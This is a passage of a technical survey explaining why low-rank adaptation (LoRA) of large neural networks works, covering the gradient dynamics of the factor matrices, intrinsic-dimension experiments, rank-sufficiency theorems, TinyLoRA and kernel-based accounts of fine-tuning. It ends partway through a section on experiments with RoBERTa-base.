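# Why low-rank adaptation of large models works: theories of its training dynamics and of its starting point

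## What low-rank adaptation does and what needs explaining

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, adapts a large pretrained neural network to a new task while training far fewer parameters than the network contains. It keeps the existing weights fixed and trains a correction to some of them, restricted to the product of two thin matrices. *LORA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method for large language models, and it has since become a standard way to fine-tune them. It is useful in practice because it reduces the memory needed for training. It interests theorists because such a restricted correction often does as well as retraining every weight, which nobody had an obvious reason to expect.

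### The weight matrix and its correction

Most of the computation in a neural network is multiplying lists of numbers by matrices. A layer that takes an input x with n entries and returns m entries computes Wx, where the weight matrix W has m rows and n columns. The loss is a single number that measures the network's errors on a set of examples. Gradient descent repeatedly moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate η sets the length of the step. Pretraining does this on a very large, general dataset and ends with some matrix W₀. Fine-tuning continues from W₀ on a smaller dataset for a particular task. In full fine-tuning every entry may change, so W₀ becomes W₀ + ΔW with no restriction on ΔW.

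LoRA restricts the rank of ΔW, which is the number of linearly independent columns. A matrix of rank one is a column times a row, uvᵀ. Applied to an input x, it returns u multiplied by the dot product of v and x. A matrix of rank r is a sum of r such pieces. The singular value decomposition writes any matrix in this way, as σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, where the u's are perpendicular to each other, as are the v's, and the strengths σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … are the singular values. Keeping only the first r terms gives the best approximation of rank r, with a squared error equal to the sum of the squares of the omitted singular values. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation* (Balzano, Ding and colleagues, 2026) traces this theorem to Schmidt in 1907 and Eckart and Young in 1936. The theorem implies that a low-rank matrix can closely approximate a full-rank one whose singular values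 fall off fast.

The LoRA update is

W = W₀ + sBA,

where B is m by r, A is r by n, and W₀ is frozen. The matrix A takes the layer's input down to r numbers and B takes those r numbers up to the size of the output. The user chooses the rank r and the fixed multiplier s, usually a constant alpha divided by r. In the standard start A has random entries and B is zero, so the product BA vanishes and training begins exactly at the pretrained model.

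For a 4096 × 4096 weight matrix, full fine-tuning trains 16,777,216 numbers. LoRA at r = 16 trains 16 × (4096 + 4096) = 131,072, or 0.78% as many. The update has slightly fewer degrees of freedom than that, because replacing B with BM and A with M⁻¹A, for any invertible r × r matrix M, leaves the product BA unchanged. This redundancy removes r² = 256 degrees of freedom.

Hu and colleagues used LoRA to adapt GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, by training only 4.7 million parameters. LoRA scored 73.4% on WikiSQL, a test of turning questions into database queries, and full fine-tuning scored 73.8%. Scores on that test vary by about half a point between runs, so the two methods perform about equally. On MultiNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, LoRA scored 91.7% and full fine-tuning 89.5%. LoRA also reduced memory use during training from 1.2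 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, because the optimiser no longer keeps running statistics for the frozen weights. After training, one can add sBA into W₀, and the adapted model then runs exactly as fast as the original.

### What gradient descent does to the two factors

Write G for the full gradient, the m by n matrix of derivatives of the loss with respect to the entries of W. A small change dW in the weights changes the loss by ⟨G, dW⟩, the sum of the products of matching entries. If the factors change by dB and dA, the weights change by s(dB·A + B·dA), and the loss changes by

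⟨G, s dB·A⟩ + ⟨G, s B·dA⟩ = ⟨sGAᵀ, dB⟩ + ⟨sBᵀG, dA⟩.

The gradient is therefore sGAᵀ for B and sBᵀG for A. Much of LoRA's peculiar behaviour follows from the fact that each factor's gradient contains the other factor.

If A and B both start at zero, both gradients are zero and gradient descent never moves. This starting point is a saddle, a point with zero gradient from which the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. Near it, the loss is approximately L(W₀) + s⟨G, BA⟩, where L(W₀) is the loss of the pretrained model. Let u₁ and v₁ be the top left and right singular vectors of G, and σ₁ their singular value. For a small number t, setting one column of B to −tu₁ and the matching row of A to tv₁ᵀ lowers the loss by about st²σ₁, and flipping the sign of B raises it by the same amount. Hayou, Ghosh and Yu (2024), in *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics*, give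 this as the reason why one factor has to start nonzero. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) includes a proof that momentum, weight decay and Adam, the adaptive optimiser most people use with LoRA, also stay at the saddle, because they compute their steps from the same zero gradients and the current parameters, which are also zero.

The same work shows that the lopsidedness of the usual start is unavoidable. Call a start balanced if BᵀB = cAAᵀ for some positive c, meaning roughly that the two factors are of matching size and shape. If BA is also zero, then

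0 = (BA)ᵀBA = AᵀBᵀBA = c(AᵀA)²,

so A must be zero, and then B must be zero as well. A start that reproduces the pretrained model exactly can therefore be balanced or able to move, but not both. (Which of the two factors gets the random numbers turns out to affect how large a learning rate training tolerates.)

Now take the standard start, with A = A₀ random and B = 0. The gradient for A is sBᵀG = 0, so at the first step of plain gradient descent A stays where it is and only B moves, to B₁ = −ηsGA₀ᵀ. The change in the weight matrix is

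sB₁A₀ = −ηs²GA₀ᵀA₀.

Full fine-tuning would have made the change −ηG. The difference is the factor s²A₀ᵀA₀, an n by n matrix of rank at most r. Hao, Cao and Mou (2024), in *FLORA*, describe it as compression followed by decompression. A₀ᵀ reduces each row of the gradient from n numbers to r, and A₀ expands the r numbers back to n. This operation is usually called a random projection, although A₀ᵀA₀ is not strictly a projection because it also stretches what it keeps. Adam divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of its size, so under Adam B's first step is close to −η times the signs of the entries of GA₀ᵀ, and one of the two factors of s drops out.

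If the entries of A₀ are independent with mean zero and standard deviation ε, the average of A₀ᵀA₀ over many random draws is rε² times the identity matrix, so on average the first step points exactly along the full gradient. Hao and colleagues also prove that a rank growing only with the logarithm of n is enough to bring every entry of A₀ᵀA₀/(rε²) close to the corresponding entry of the identity.

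But a training run uses a single draw of A₀, not an average over many, and the small errors in the entries of A₀ᵀA₀, about 16.8 million of them when n = 4096, add up. For Gaussian entries, the expected squared error of the rescaled step is (n + 1)/r times the squared size of G, or about 256 times at r = 16. The cosine of the angle between the step and the full-gradient step is only about 0.06, so the two very likely point in very different directions. LoRA's first step still lowers the loss to first order, changing it by −ηs²‖GA₀ᵀ‖², which is negative unless GA₀ᵀ = 0.

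From the second step on, B is no longer zero, so A changes too. A's first change is of order η², and it is multiplied in the weight matrix by B, which is of order η, so its effect on W is of order η³. A lemma in *LoRA Provides Differential Privacy by Design via Random Sketching* (2024) generalizes this. With s = 1, the total change in the weights after T steps is −η times the sum of the T full gradients, each multiplied by A₀ᵀA₀, up to terms of order η³. Each gradient is evaluated at the weights LoRA has reached at that step.

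Hao and colleagues checked the approximation in a small experiment on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. They used a simple network with a rank-8 correction to a 768 by 768 layer. Training B alone gave a learning curve close to ordinary LoRA's. When they drew a fresh random matrix at every step and applied the compressed gradient directly to the weights, they recovered most of the performance of full gradient descent. This suggests that LoRA's handicap in this setting came more from being confined to the same r directions throughout training than from the noise of any one projection.

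*Stochastic Projections and Rank-Aware Learning Rates for Federated LoRA* (2026) concludes more strongly that the A matrices act more as random perturbations than as carriers of knowledge. The equivalence is exact when A is frozen, but when both factors are trained it is an approximation for small learning rates, and *LoRA-GA$^2$* (2026) limits it to a short horizon. Hao and colleagues need the learning rate η to be much smaller than 1/L, where L bounds the size of the summed gradients. Long runs at the large learning rates common with LoRA are not guaranteed to meet this condition.

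### Three questions that often run together

None of this algebra explains why the method works. Hu and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the mechanism behind fine-tuning or LoRA was "far from clear", and *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey of open problems, still describes the theory of LoRA's training dynamics as limited. Part of the difficulty is that "why does LoRA work?" combines several questions with different answers. When a LoRA run falls short of full fine-tuning, the final score alone does not show why. There may be no matrix of rank r that performs well enough, in which case the remedy is a higher rank. A good matrix may exist, but training settled on a different one. Or training may have been approaching the good matrix, but the learning rate was too low to reach it in the number of steps used.

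**Does a good low-rank update exist?** This question is about matrices and tasks, not the training algorithm. The common explanation, according to *ODELoRA* (2026), is that adapting to a task requires movement in only a few directions, so a low-rank change is enough. Work on expressive power also addresses this question. Nwemadji, Loureiro and Barbier (2026), in *When pre-training hurts LoRA fine-tuning*, credit Zeng and Lee with conditions on the rank under which LoRA can accurately approximate a given target function. The answer surely depends on the task. Hu and colleagues did not expect a small rank r to work for every task, and gave the example of a downstream task in a different language from the pretraining data.

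The singular values of ΔW after full fine-tuning are imperfect evidence on this point. Fast decay shows that a low-rank matrix lies near the ΔW that full fine-tuning found, but discarding the small remainder can still change the loss considerably if the loss is sensitive in that direction. Slow decay does not rule out a good low-rank update, since many different updates may fit the same data.

**Does gradient descent find it?** If the loss were convex, that is, bowl-shaped, with no local minimum worse than the best one, gradient descent would find a good solution whenever one exists. But the product BA makes the loss non-convex in B and A even when it is convex in W. In the smallest case, each factor is a single number and the loss is (ba − 1)²/2. The points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both have zero loss, but the point halfway between them, (0, 0), has loss 1/2, which is impossible for a convex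 function. The only obstacle in this toy case is the saddle at zero. With large matrices and a nonlinear network there may also be spurious local minima, where training can settle although a better solution exists.

Three accounts address how training finds a low-rank solution. The linearised account assumes that fine-tuning changes the network so little that its output is nearly a first-order function of the weight change. Nwemadji and colleagues summarise a result by Jang and co-authors that, in this regime, no spurious local minima remain once the rank reaches about the square root of the number of training examples. The linearised account also bears on whether a low-rank solution exists, because it gives a bound on the rank that a solution needs. The landscape account drops the linearisation. *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum or It Fails* (Kim, Kim and Ryu,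 2025) argues that spurious minima may exist but have high rank and large magnitude, far from where LoRA starts. The third account follows the path of training, and holds that gradient descent from a near-zero start builds up a few strong directions and leaves the rest almost untouched. *Rank-Accuracy Trade-off for LoRA* (2026) gives an especially clear example, in which BA is trained to approximate a fixed matrix from a start aligned with that matrix's singular directions, and its singular values converge to the r largest of the target.

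**How do the starting values and the learning rate affect the speed and the result?** At the standard start, B's gradient is proportional to the size of A₀, so under plain gradient descent a smaller ε means that training leaves the starting point more slowly. The length of the first step depends on s, η and ε together. Changing one of them while holding the others fixed therefore also changes the effective speed of training, which complicates most comparisons of starting schemes.

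Hayou and colleagues attribute the advantage of starting with a random A and a zero B to the larger learning rates this allows. *LoRA-One* (2025) represents the informed-start account, in which random directions waste effort and a single step of the full gradient could supply nearly all the directions LoRA needs. Nwemadji and colleagues study the pretrained weights, which are also part of training's starting point, and prove in a simplified model that stronger pretraining can slow LoRA down even when the old and new tasks are well aligned.

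*A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (2026) analyzes a solvable model of a small network that learns one task and then, through LoRA, a second. It finds that raising the rank improves transfer only until the rank matches the number of directions the second task really involves. It also finds that LoRA's starting point slows adaptation to the second task. The first result concerns what update exists, and the second concerns how fast the network learns.

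## The view that adaptation needs only a small change

The common explanation of LoRA's success is that pretraining has already given the network most of the abilities a new task requires, so even a very restricted set of adjustments is likely to contain a good one. The first evidence for this view came from experiments that did not involve low-rank matrices but measured how many independent directions a network's parameters must be able to move in for it to learn a task.

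### Intrinsic dimension

*Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Li et al., 2018) begins with an artificial problem that has an exact answer. The task is to choose 1,000 numbers, in ten groups of 100, so that the first group sums to 1, the second to 2, and so on. These ten equations have a flat set of solutions with 990 dimensions, inside a space of 1,000. The intrinsic dimension is the difference, 10. It counts the conditions a solution must meet, regardless of the number of parameters.

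Nobody can compute the set of solutions for a real neural network, so Li and colleagues probe it with random slices. Let D be the number of weights. Draw a random starting point θ₀ and a random D by d matrix P, and freeze both. Then train only a list z of d numbers, starting from zero, and set the weights to

θ = θ₀ + Pz.

Training proceeds as usual, except that the weights can move in only d directions. In the artificial problem, a random slice meets the set of solutions with probability one if it has at least ten dimensions, and with probability zero otherwise. Similarly, in three-dimensional space, a random line meets a random plane but misses another random line. The measured intrinsic dimension is the smallest d that works, found by repeating the training with larger and larger d. For real networks this is an estimate, because a slice may miss a curved set of solutions even when d is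 at least the true intrinsic dimension.

It also needs a definition of "works". Li and colleagues first required performance indistinguishable from ordinary training, but the measured dimension then depended on tiny differences in accuracy, so it varied widely and was sometimes nearly as high as D. They settled on 90% of ordinary performance. By this standard, a network with 199,210 weights needed about 750 dimensions to classify handwritten digits. Across twenty networks of the same type, the number of weights varied by a factor of 24, but the measured dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33. Extra weights seem to have added more ways of solving the problem without making it harder. The type of network does matter, since a convolutional network needed only about 290 dimensions for the same digits.

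Random slices also use more dimensions than necessary. *Low Dimensional Landscape Hypothesis is True* (2021) describes slices chosen by analysing the path of a training run, which cut the dimension by about a factor of ten and brought accuracy close to that of ordinary training. But such a slice already contains information about where training ends. In the extreme case, the straight line from the starting weights to the trained weights is a one-dimensional slice that contains a solution, whatever the task. A low dimension count is therefore informative only if the slice was fixed before training, as it was for Li and colleagues.

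### A few hundred numbers for a language task

In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) applied the same method to pretrained language models. Here θ₀ is the vector of pretrained weights, so z = 0 reproduces the pretrained model, just as BA = 0 does in LoRA. Storing a dense P with d = 1,000 for RoBERTa-Large, a language model with 355 million parameters, would have taken 1.42 terabytes, so they used a product of structured random matrices, which a computer can apply without storing P. In their better version, some of the d numbers are scale factors, one per layer, so training can concentrate the movement in the layers where it helps most.

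With this version, RoBERTa-Large reached the 90% mark on MRPC with 207 trained numbers. MRPC tests whether two sentences paraphrase each other and has about 3,700 training examples. On QQP, which tests the same thing for pairs of questions and has 363,000 examples, the model needed 774. BERT-Base, an earlier and smaller model, needed 1,608 on MRPC and 8,030 on QQP.

Aghajanyan and colleagues also trained a smaller RoBERTa from scratch and measured the dimension of six tasks every 10,000 steps. The dimension fell steadily during pretraining, although pretraining never used data from those tasks, and it was lower throughout for easy tasks than for hard ones. Across a wide range of published models, larger ones tended to have lower dimensions. This second trend is harder to attribute to size alone because the models also differed in how they were pretrained, and training a matched series of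 sizes would have taken too much compute. Aghajanyan and colleagues interpret both trends in terms of compression. In their view, the pretrained model serves as a shared reference that reduces how many numbers it takes to describe a new task, and a better reference reduces that number further.

These measurements are from 2020, and the models are small by current standards. The 90% mark is also lenient. If a fully fine-tuned model answers 85% of yes-or-no questions correctly, the mark is 76.5%. Guessing gets 50%, so the restricted model needs only about three quarters of the full improvement over chance. Li and colleagues had trouble using a 100% standard, which suggests that the last quarter may need many more directions.

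### Rank and direction in GPT-3

Inspired by these results, Hu and colleagues hypothesised that the weight change in fine-tuning has a low "intrinsic rank", and tested this on GPT-3 in three ways. They studied the attention layers, which combine information from different positions in a text. The query and key matrices determine how much each position draws on the others, and the value matrix determines what information passes between them.

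They first varied the rank. The table gives accuracy in percent; repeated runs differ by about 0.5 on WikiSQL and 0.1 on MultiNLI.

| Test | Matrices adapted | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 4 | r = 8 | r = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiSQL | Query | 68.8 | 69.6 | 70.5 | 70.4 | 70.0 |
| WikiSQL | Query and value | 73.4 | 73.3 | 73.7 | 73.8 | 73.5 |
| MultiNLI | Query | 90.7 | 90.9 | 91.1 | 90.7 | 90.7 |
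| MultiNLI | Query and value | 91.3 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 91.6 | 91.4 |

When LoRA adapts two matrices per layer, rank 1 does about as well as rank 64. The choice of matrices matters more than the rank. On WikiSQL, rank 1 on both matrices beats rank 64 on the query matrix alone by more than three points. On GPT-2 Medium, a much smaller model, the loss on held-out restaurant descriptions fell from 1.23 at rank 1 to 1.16 at rank 16 and then stayed flat up to rank 512. Hu and colleagues had tuned some of the settings at rank 4, so the other ranks might have done better with their own tuning.

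The second test compared the directions that different runs learned. Hu and colleagues trained GPT-3 once with r = 8 and once with r = 64, and took the right singular vectors of each trained A, which are directions in the layer's input. Let U collect the top i directions of one run and U′ the top j of the other, as columns. The overlap is

φ = ‖UᵀU′‖² / min(i, j),

where ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. It equals 1 when the smaller set of directions lies entirely within the span of the larger, and 0 when the two are perpendicular. The top direction of the two runs overlapped by more than 0.5. For two random directions in GPT-3's 12,288 dimensions the average would be 1/12,288, so this is very unlikely to be chance. The remaining directions overlapped much less. Hu and colleagues conclude that the top directions are the useful ones and that the others may be mostly noise accumulated during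 training.

The runs agree on the top direction, which is good evidence that the task favours it. Their differences in the other directions are harder to interpret. Because A changes slowly at first, many of its weaker directions may be left over from the random starting values. Some could also be useful, with each run settling on a different set that has the same effect.

In the third test, Hu and colleagues compared the update ΔW with the pretrained matrix W₀ for a query matrix in the middle of the network. They took the left and right singular vectors of ΔW, U and V, and measured how strongly W₀ already acts along them by the size of UᵀW₀V, where the size of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. At r = 4 this size was 0.32, compared with 0.02 for random directions and 21.67 for the strongest directions of W₀ itself. The update seems to use directions that are present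 in W₀ but weak there. The size of ΔW was 6.91, and Hu and colleagues call the ratio of 6.91 to 0.32, about 21.5, an amplification factor. At r = 64 the factor is only about 2, which they take as further evidence that few directions need amplifying.

The ratio alone is weak evidence of amplification, however, because an update of the same size along random directions would score 6.91/0.02, or about 345, without amplifying anything. The comparison of 0.32 with 0.02 supports the interpretation, because it shows that W₀ acts sixteen times more strongly along the learned directions than along random ones.

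### Few parameters do not imply low rank

The step from low intrinsic dimension to low rank is an analogy, because neither property implies the other. If an update has the form ΔW = tI, where I is the n by n identity matrix and t is the only trained number, it has full rank whenever t is not zero. In the other direction, the 4096 × 4096 matrices of rank one have 8,191 degrees of freedom. A rank-1 update to the query and value matrices of all 96 layers of GPT-3 contains 4.7 million numbers, over 20,000 times as many as the 207 that sufficed for RoBERTa-Large on MRPC.

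The random-slice experiments are an example of updates with few parameters but high rank. If P has independent Gaussian entries, the part of Pz that belongs to any one weight matrix also has independent Gaussian entries, so it has full rank with probability one, even at d = 1. The updates that fine-tuned RoBERTa with a few hundred numbers therefore very probably had full rank in every layer. The experiments show that a small family of updates can be enough, but they are not evidence that those updates must have low rank.

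Both kinds of experiment fit the idea that a task imposes only a few hundred conditions on hundreds of millions of weights. The set of solutions would then be enormous, and many different families of updates would come close to it. Random slices would be one such family and low-rank matrices another, chosen because they take little memory and are fast to compute with, not because low rank is a property of the task. This would also explain why LoRA runs can differ in most of their directions and still score equally well. Deriving a bound on the rank from the number of conditions requires a further assumption about how the network responds to changes in its weights, which the linearised account supplies.

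### What rank guarantees a solution

In *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, Zeng and Lee (2023) ask what rank is enough for LoRA to make a given frozen network match a given target network exactly on every input.

The central idea is clearest in a network with two layers and no nonlinearity, which computes W₂W₁x. Add corrections Δ₁ and Δ₂, each of rank at most r. The product changes by

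(W₂ + Δ₂)(W₁ + Δ₁) − W₂W₁ = W₂Δ₁ + Δ₂(W₁ + Δ₁).

Each term on the right has rank at most r, so the whole change has rank at most 2r. With N layers the limit is Nr. Zeng and Lee prove that LoRA can reach this limit if certain matrices are invertible. The smallest possible error, measured by the largest singular value of what remains, is then the (Nr + 1)th singular value of the gap between the target matrix and the frozen product. This error is zero once Nr reaches the rank of the gap, so a deeper model can close the same gap with a lower rank in each layer.

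The result extends to networks with ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. The construction sets the layers' biases, the constants added before each ReLU, so high that most of the ReLUs never cut anything off. A block of frozen layers then behaves like a single layer and can be adapted to match one layer of the target. If the frozen network is M times as deep as the target and both have the same width, a rank of width/M is enough, even if the frozen weights are random. For example, a frozen network with 32 layers of width 4,096 can be adapted at rank 512 to match any target with 4 layers of that width, apart from exceptional cases. This requires training about twice as many numbers as the target has weights. By contrast, if the first layer is random and stays frozen, retraining all the later layers cannot reproduce even a one-layer target.

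When the target transformer has the same depth as the frozen one, a rank of half the embedding size (the width of the vectors passed between layers) is sufficient. Half is enough because attention multiplies its matrices in pairs, such as query with key, and two corrections of rank r can change the product by rank 2r. For GPT-3, the sufficient rank is 12,288/2 = 6,144.

This theorem shows that a rank of 6,144 is enough, not that it is necessary, so LoRA's success on GPT-3 at r = 8 does not contradict it. But the theorem cannot explain that success, because its threshold is 768 times the rank LoRA used. The threshold is so high because the theorem covers every target network, including those unrelated to the frozen one, and requires an exact match on every input. Fine-tuning needs only a good approximation on the task's inputs, and many different networks could serve as the target.

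The theorem also has a sharper form, in which the sufficient rank is half the largest rank gap between corresponding blocks of the two networks. If some network that solves the task has a gap of at most 16 from the pretrained one in every block, then r = 8 suffices. The theorem takes this gap as given, but a theory of why low-rank adaptation works must explain why such a network exists. The theorem also assumes a transformer without skip connections, the paths that carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, and it shows only that suitable matrices exist, not that training finds them.

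In small experiments with layers of width 16 and a network twice as deep as its target, the error reached nearly zero at rank 8, as the theorems predict. When the frozen network had been pretrained on related data, a lower rank was enough. At low ranks in the ReLU networks, gradient descent found better corrections than the ones constructed in the proof, so the theory overstates the error there.

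### Learning to reason with 13 parameters

The strongest current evidence for the small-change view comes from reinforcement learning. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, devised a method called TinyLoRA, in which the update to each matrix is

W = W₀ + UΣ(v₁Q₁ + … + v_kQ_k)Vᵀ.

Here U, Σ and V contain the top r singular vectors and singular values of W₀, and the Q's are fixed random r by r matrices. Training changes only the k numbers v₁, …, v_k. Weight matrices can share v's, and if all of them do, the entire model can have as few as one trained parameter. The main experiments use r = 2. This family is therefore low in both dimension and rank, unlike the random slices.

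Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems. The training algorithm samples several solutions to each problem, checks the final answers, and makes the more successful solutions more likely. The model reached 91% accuracy with 13 trained parameters (26 bytes) and 95% with 120. It is less clear how much the model improved, because the paper gives the untrained model's accuracy as 76% in the text but 88.2% in the table of results across several benchmarks. The higher figure would reduce the gain at 13 parameters from 15 points to 3 or 4.

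The results on harder problems are more convincing. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, the same model scored 40.3% without training, 50.1% with 13 trained parameters, 53.2% with 196 and 55.2% with all its parameters trained. Training 13 parameters therefore gave about two thirds of the gain from full training.

Supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce written solutions, did much worse at this size. It reached 83% on GSM8K with 13 parameters and 84% with 120, and it needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues attribute this to how much information each method has to store. Supervised training tries to reproduce all the wording of a written solution, including many details that are irrelevant to getting the answer right. A reward for a right or wrong answer provides at most one bit of information per attempt.

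A large number of parameters is not the same as a high rank here either. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, used supervised training on 1,000 worked solutions written by DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length. They adapted every attention and feed-forward matrix of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model at rank 1. This recovered between 73% and 90% of the improvement from full fine-tuning on three benchmarks; on MATH500, for example, accuracy rose from 83.4% to 91.0%, against 92.2% for full fine-tuning. The update had just under 0.03% as many parameters as the model, which still comes to millions. With a small dataset, then, supervised training may need many numbers but only one direction per matrix. (How much LoRA can absorb from large datasets, and what rank full fine-tuning updates have, are separate matters.)

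Morris and colleagues suggest that training only 13 parameters can improve a model's mathematics because the model already has the knowledge, and training mainly changes its style, for instance by making it write longer solutions. Two of their other findings fit this explanation. Larger models needed fewer trained parameters to get within 5% of full performance. Llama models needed about ten times as many as Qwen models of similar quality, perhaps because Qwen had seen similar problems in pretraining. If that is the reason, the small number of parameters needed reflects how well pretraining had prepared the model for this test more than how simple mathematical reasoning is. All of these experiments concern mathematics, and the result may not carry over to tasks that require new knowledge.

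TinyLoRA also complicates what Hu and colleagues found in GPT-3, where the learned updates used weak directions of W₀ rather than the strongest ones. TinyLoRA can use only the strongest directions, yet it works well. The tasks and training methods differ, but this again suggests that many different small updates can work.

### Short updates and guarantees about new problems

If a good update takes few bits to describe, there is a further consequence: its success on the training problems is unlikely to be luck. Suppose that N training prompts are independent draws from some distribution and that each answer scores between 0 and 1. For a single update chosen in advance, the probability that its average training score exceeds its true average by more than t is at most exp(−2Nt²). Only 2^C different updates can be written in C bits. To cover all of them with total failure probability δ, it is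 enough that 2^C exp(−2Nt²) = δ, which gives

t = √((C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2N).

The bound depends on the length of the description, not on the number of weights in the model. Aghajanyan and colleagues used an argument of this kind in 2020 to derive a bound of order √(d/N) for models trained in a d-dimensional slice. For RoBERTa-Large on MRPC, with d = 207 and N = 3,700, √(d/N) is about 0.24. Using all 355 million parameters instead gives about 310, which is useless as a bound on a score that cannot exceed 1. Their bound leaves out the constants, and it does not cover ordinary fine-tuning, because nobody had shown that gradient descent on all the weights stays within such a slice.

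Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, turn this into actual numbers for a language model with 4 billion parameters. Text generation is random, so they treat each answer as a fixed function of the prompt and a table of random noise drawn beforehand. With q answers per prompt, the true average score is then, with probability at least 1 − δ, no lower than the training score minus

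(1 + 1/√q) √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2N).

To keep C small, they first train a teacher with ordinary rank-64 LoRA and reinforcement learning. They then train a student with a TinyLoRA update to match the teacher's word-by-word predictions on text the student generates. The student has 16 trained numbers in each of 249 matrices, or 3,984 in total. Finally, they round each number to one of five values and compress the result. The frozen model, its singular vectors and the random matrices add no bits because they are fixed before training.

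For mathematics, the final update takes 7,726 bits and N is 456,285. With q = 64 and δ = 0.05, the penalty is about 8.6 percentage points. Measuring the training score on a sample of 4,096 prompts adds another 2.2 points. An update of about a million bits would push the penalty past 100 points, and the bound would then guarantee nothing. Even at rank 1, an ordinary LoRA update to the same model is too long to give a useful guarantee.

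Across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 percentage points above the untrained model's measured accuracy and 6 to 11 points below the student's. The untrained model scored only about 4% on database queries, but the scoring also required a strict output format, so part of the gain there may come from learning the format. The guarantee applies to the compressed student, not the LoRA teacher, on new prompts from the same distribution as the training prompts.

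The students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy, so a good update of under 8,000 bits exists for each of the four domains. Reinforcement learning applied directly to TinyLoRA did not find updates as good. In the mathematics runs, learning from the teacher gave about 10% higher rewards after the same number of training steps. This result also counts against the idea that tiny updates work only with sparse rewards, since the teacher's word-by-word signal carries far more information than a mark for the final answer. Supervised training may therefore have done poorly in the 13-parameter experiments partly because the model learned from solutions it had not written itself, a possibility that Morris and colleagues also raise.

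## The view that fine-tuning barely moves the network

If a pretrained model almost solves a task already, fine-tuning may change its weights so little that its outputs vary almost linearly with the change. The linearised account of LoRA assumes this. The training examples then impose linear conditions on the weight update, and counting those conditions gives a rank that is enough to meet them. The theorems are precise, but they hold only while the weights stay close to their pretrained values.

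### From a small change to a fixed kernel

Let fᵢ(θ) be the network's output on example i when its trainable weights are θ, and suppose for now that this output is a single number. Let ∇fᵢ be its derivative with respect to the weights at the starting point θ₀. In the linearised regime,

fᵢ(θ₀ + δ) ≈ fᵢ(θ₀) + ⟨∇fᵢ, δ⟩

throughout training. Suppose gradient descent takes a step on example j, where the derivative of the loss with respect to the output is χⱼ. The weights move by −ηχⱼ∇fⱼ, so the output on example i moves by

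−ηχⱼ⟨∇fᵢ, ∇fⱼ⟩ = −ηχⱼkᵢⱼ.

The numbers kᵢⱼ form the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. Each one measures how strongly training on example j affects the output on example i. The gradients stay the same in this regime, so the kernel does too. After any number of steps, the output on example i is fᵢ(θ₀) + Σⱼ cⱼkᵢⱼ, with one coefficient cⱼ per training example. The formula also holds when i is a new example. Training therefore means choosing the coefficients that minimise the loss, a problem known as kernel regression. The problem is convex and has one unknown per training example, however many weights the network has.

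Jacot and colleagues derived this description in 2018 for infinitely wide networks with random weights. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason to expect it in pretrained networks too. If two linear layers compute W₂W₁x, one training step changes each matrix in proportion to χ. The resulting change in the output has two terms proportional to χ, one from each matrix's change, and a third proportional to χ², from the product of the two changes. When the pretrained network is almost right, χ is small and the third term is negligible.

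Their general theorem assumes that χ shrinks to zero as the network gets wider. The evidence for this assumption is thin. Malladi and colleagues compared two sizes of RoBERTa, but the larger is deeper as well as wider. The average χ was lower in the larger model on four of nine tasks, the same on two and higher on three.

### What LoRA does to the kernel

Take a layer with weight matrix W. On example i, let xᵢ be the layer's input and gᵢ the derivative of the network's output with respect to the layer's output. The derivative with respect to W is gᵢxᵢᵀ, so under full fine-tuning the layer contributes

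⟨gᵢ, gⱼ⟩⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩

to the kernel. At LoRA's standard start only B has a nonzero derivative, sgᵢ(Axᵢ)ᵀ, and the contribution becomes

s²⟨gᵢ, gⱼ⟩⟨Axᵢ, Axⱼ⟩ = s²⟨gᵢ, gⱼ⟩ xᵢᵀAᵀAxⱼ.

Since AᵀA averages to rε² times the identity, LoRA's kernel is on average the full kernel multiplied by s²rε², a constant that the learning rate can absorb. In this account A never learns anything. It stays at its random start, and LoRA solves the same regression problem as full fine-tuning with some noise in the kernel. (From the reversed start, the random matrix compresses the g's instead of the x's.)

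At the ranks people use, the noise is large. Suppose the entries of A are Gaussian with ε² = 1/r and x has length one. Then ‖Ax‖² has mean 1 and standard deviation √(2/r), which is 0.5 at r = 8. Reducing this to 0.05 would take a rank of 800. Malladi and colleagues bound the error over all pairs of N examples. If every xᵢ and gᵢ has length at most one, the probability that any kernel entry is off by τ or more is at most

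4N² exp(−(τ² − τ³)r/4).

With N = 32 and τ = 0.5, the bound stays above one, and so guarantees nothing, until r reaches 267.

This bound is for a single layer, but LoRA usually adapts many matrices, each with its own random A, so some of the errors cancel. RoBERTa-base has 24 query and value matrices. If they contributed equally and their errors were independent, the spread at r = 8 would fall from 0.5 to about 0.1. The single-layer calculation may therefore overstate how much rank 8 distorts the kernel. But the proof that LoRA training stays in the linearised regime does not help at small ranks, because it lets r grow in proportion to the width of the network.

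### Fourteen language tasks

Malladi and colleagues tested the kernel description on RoBERTa-base, a model with 125 million parameters, using 14 classification tasks and mostly 16 or 64 training examples per label. They computed the kernel from the pretrained network, solved the regression problem, and compared the result with ordinary fine-tuning.

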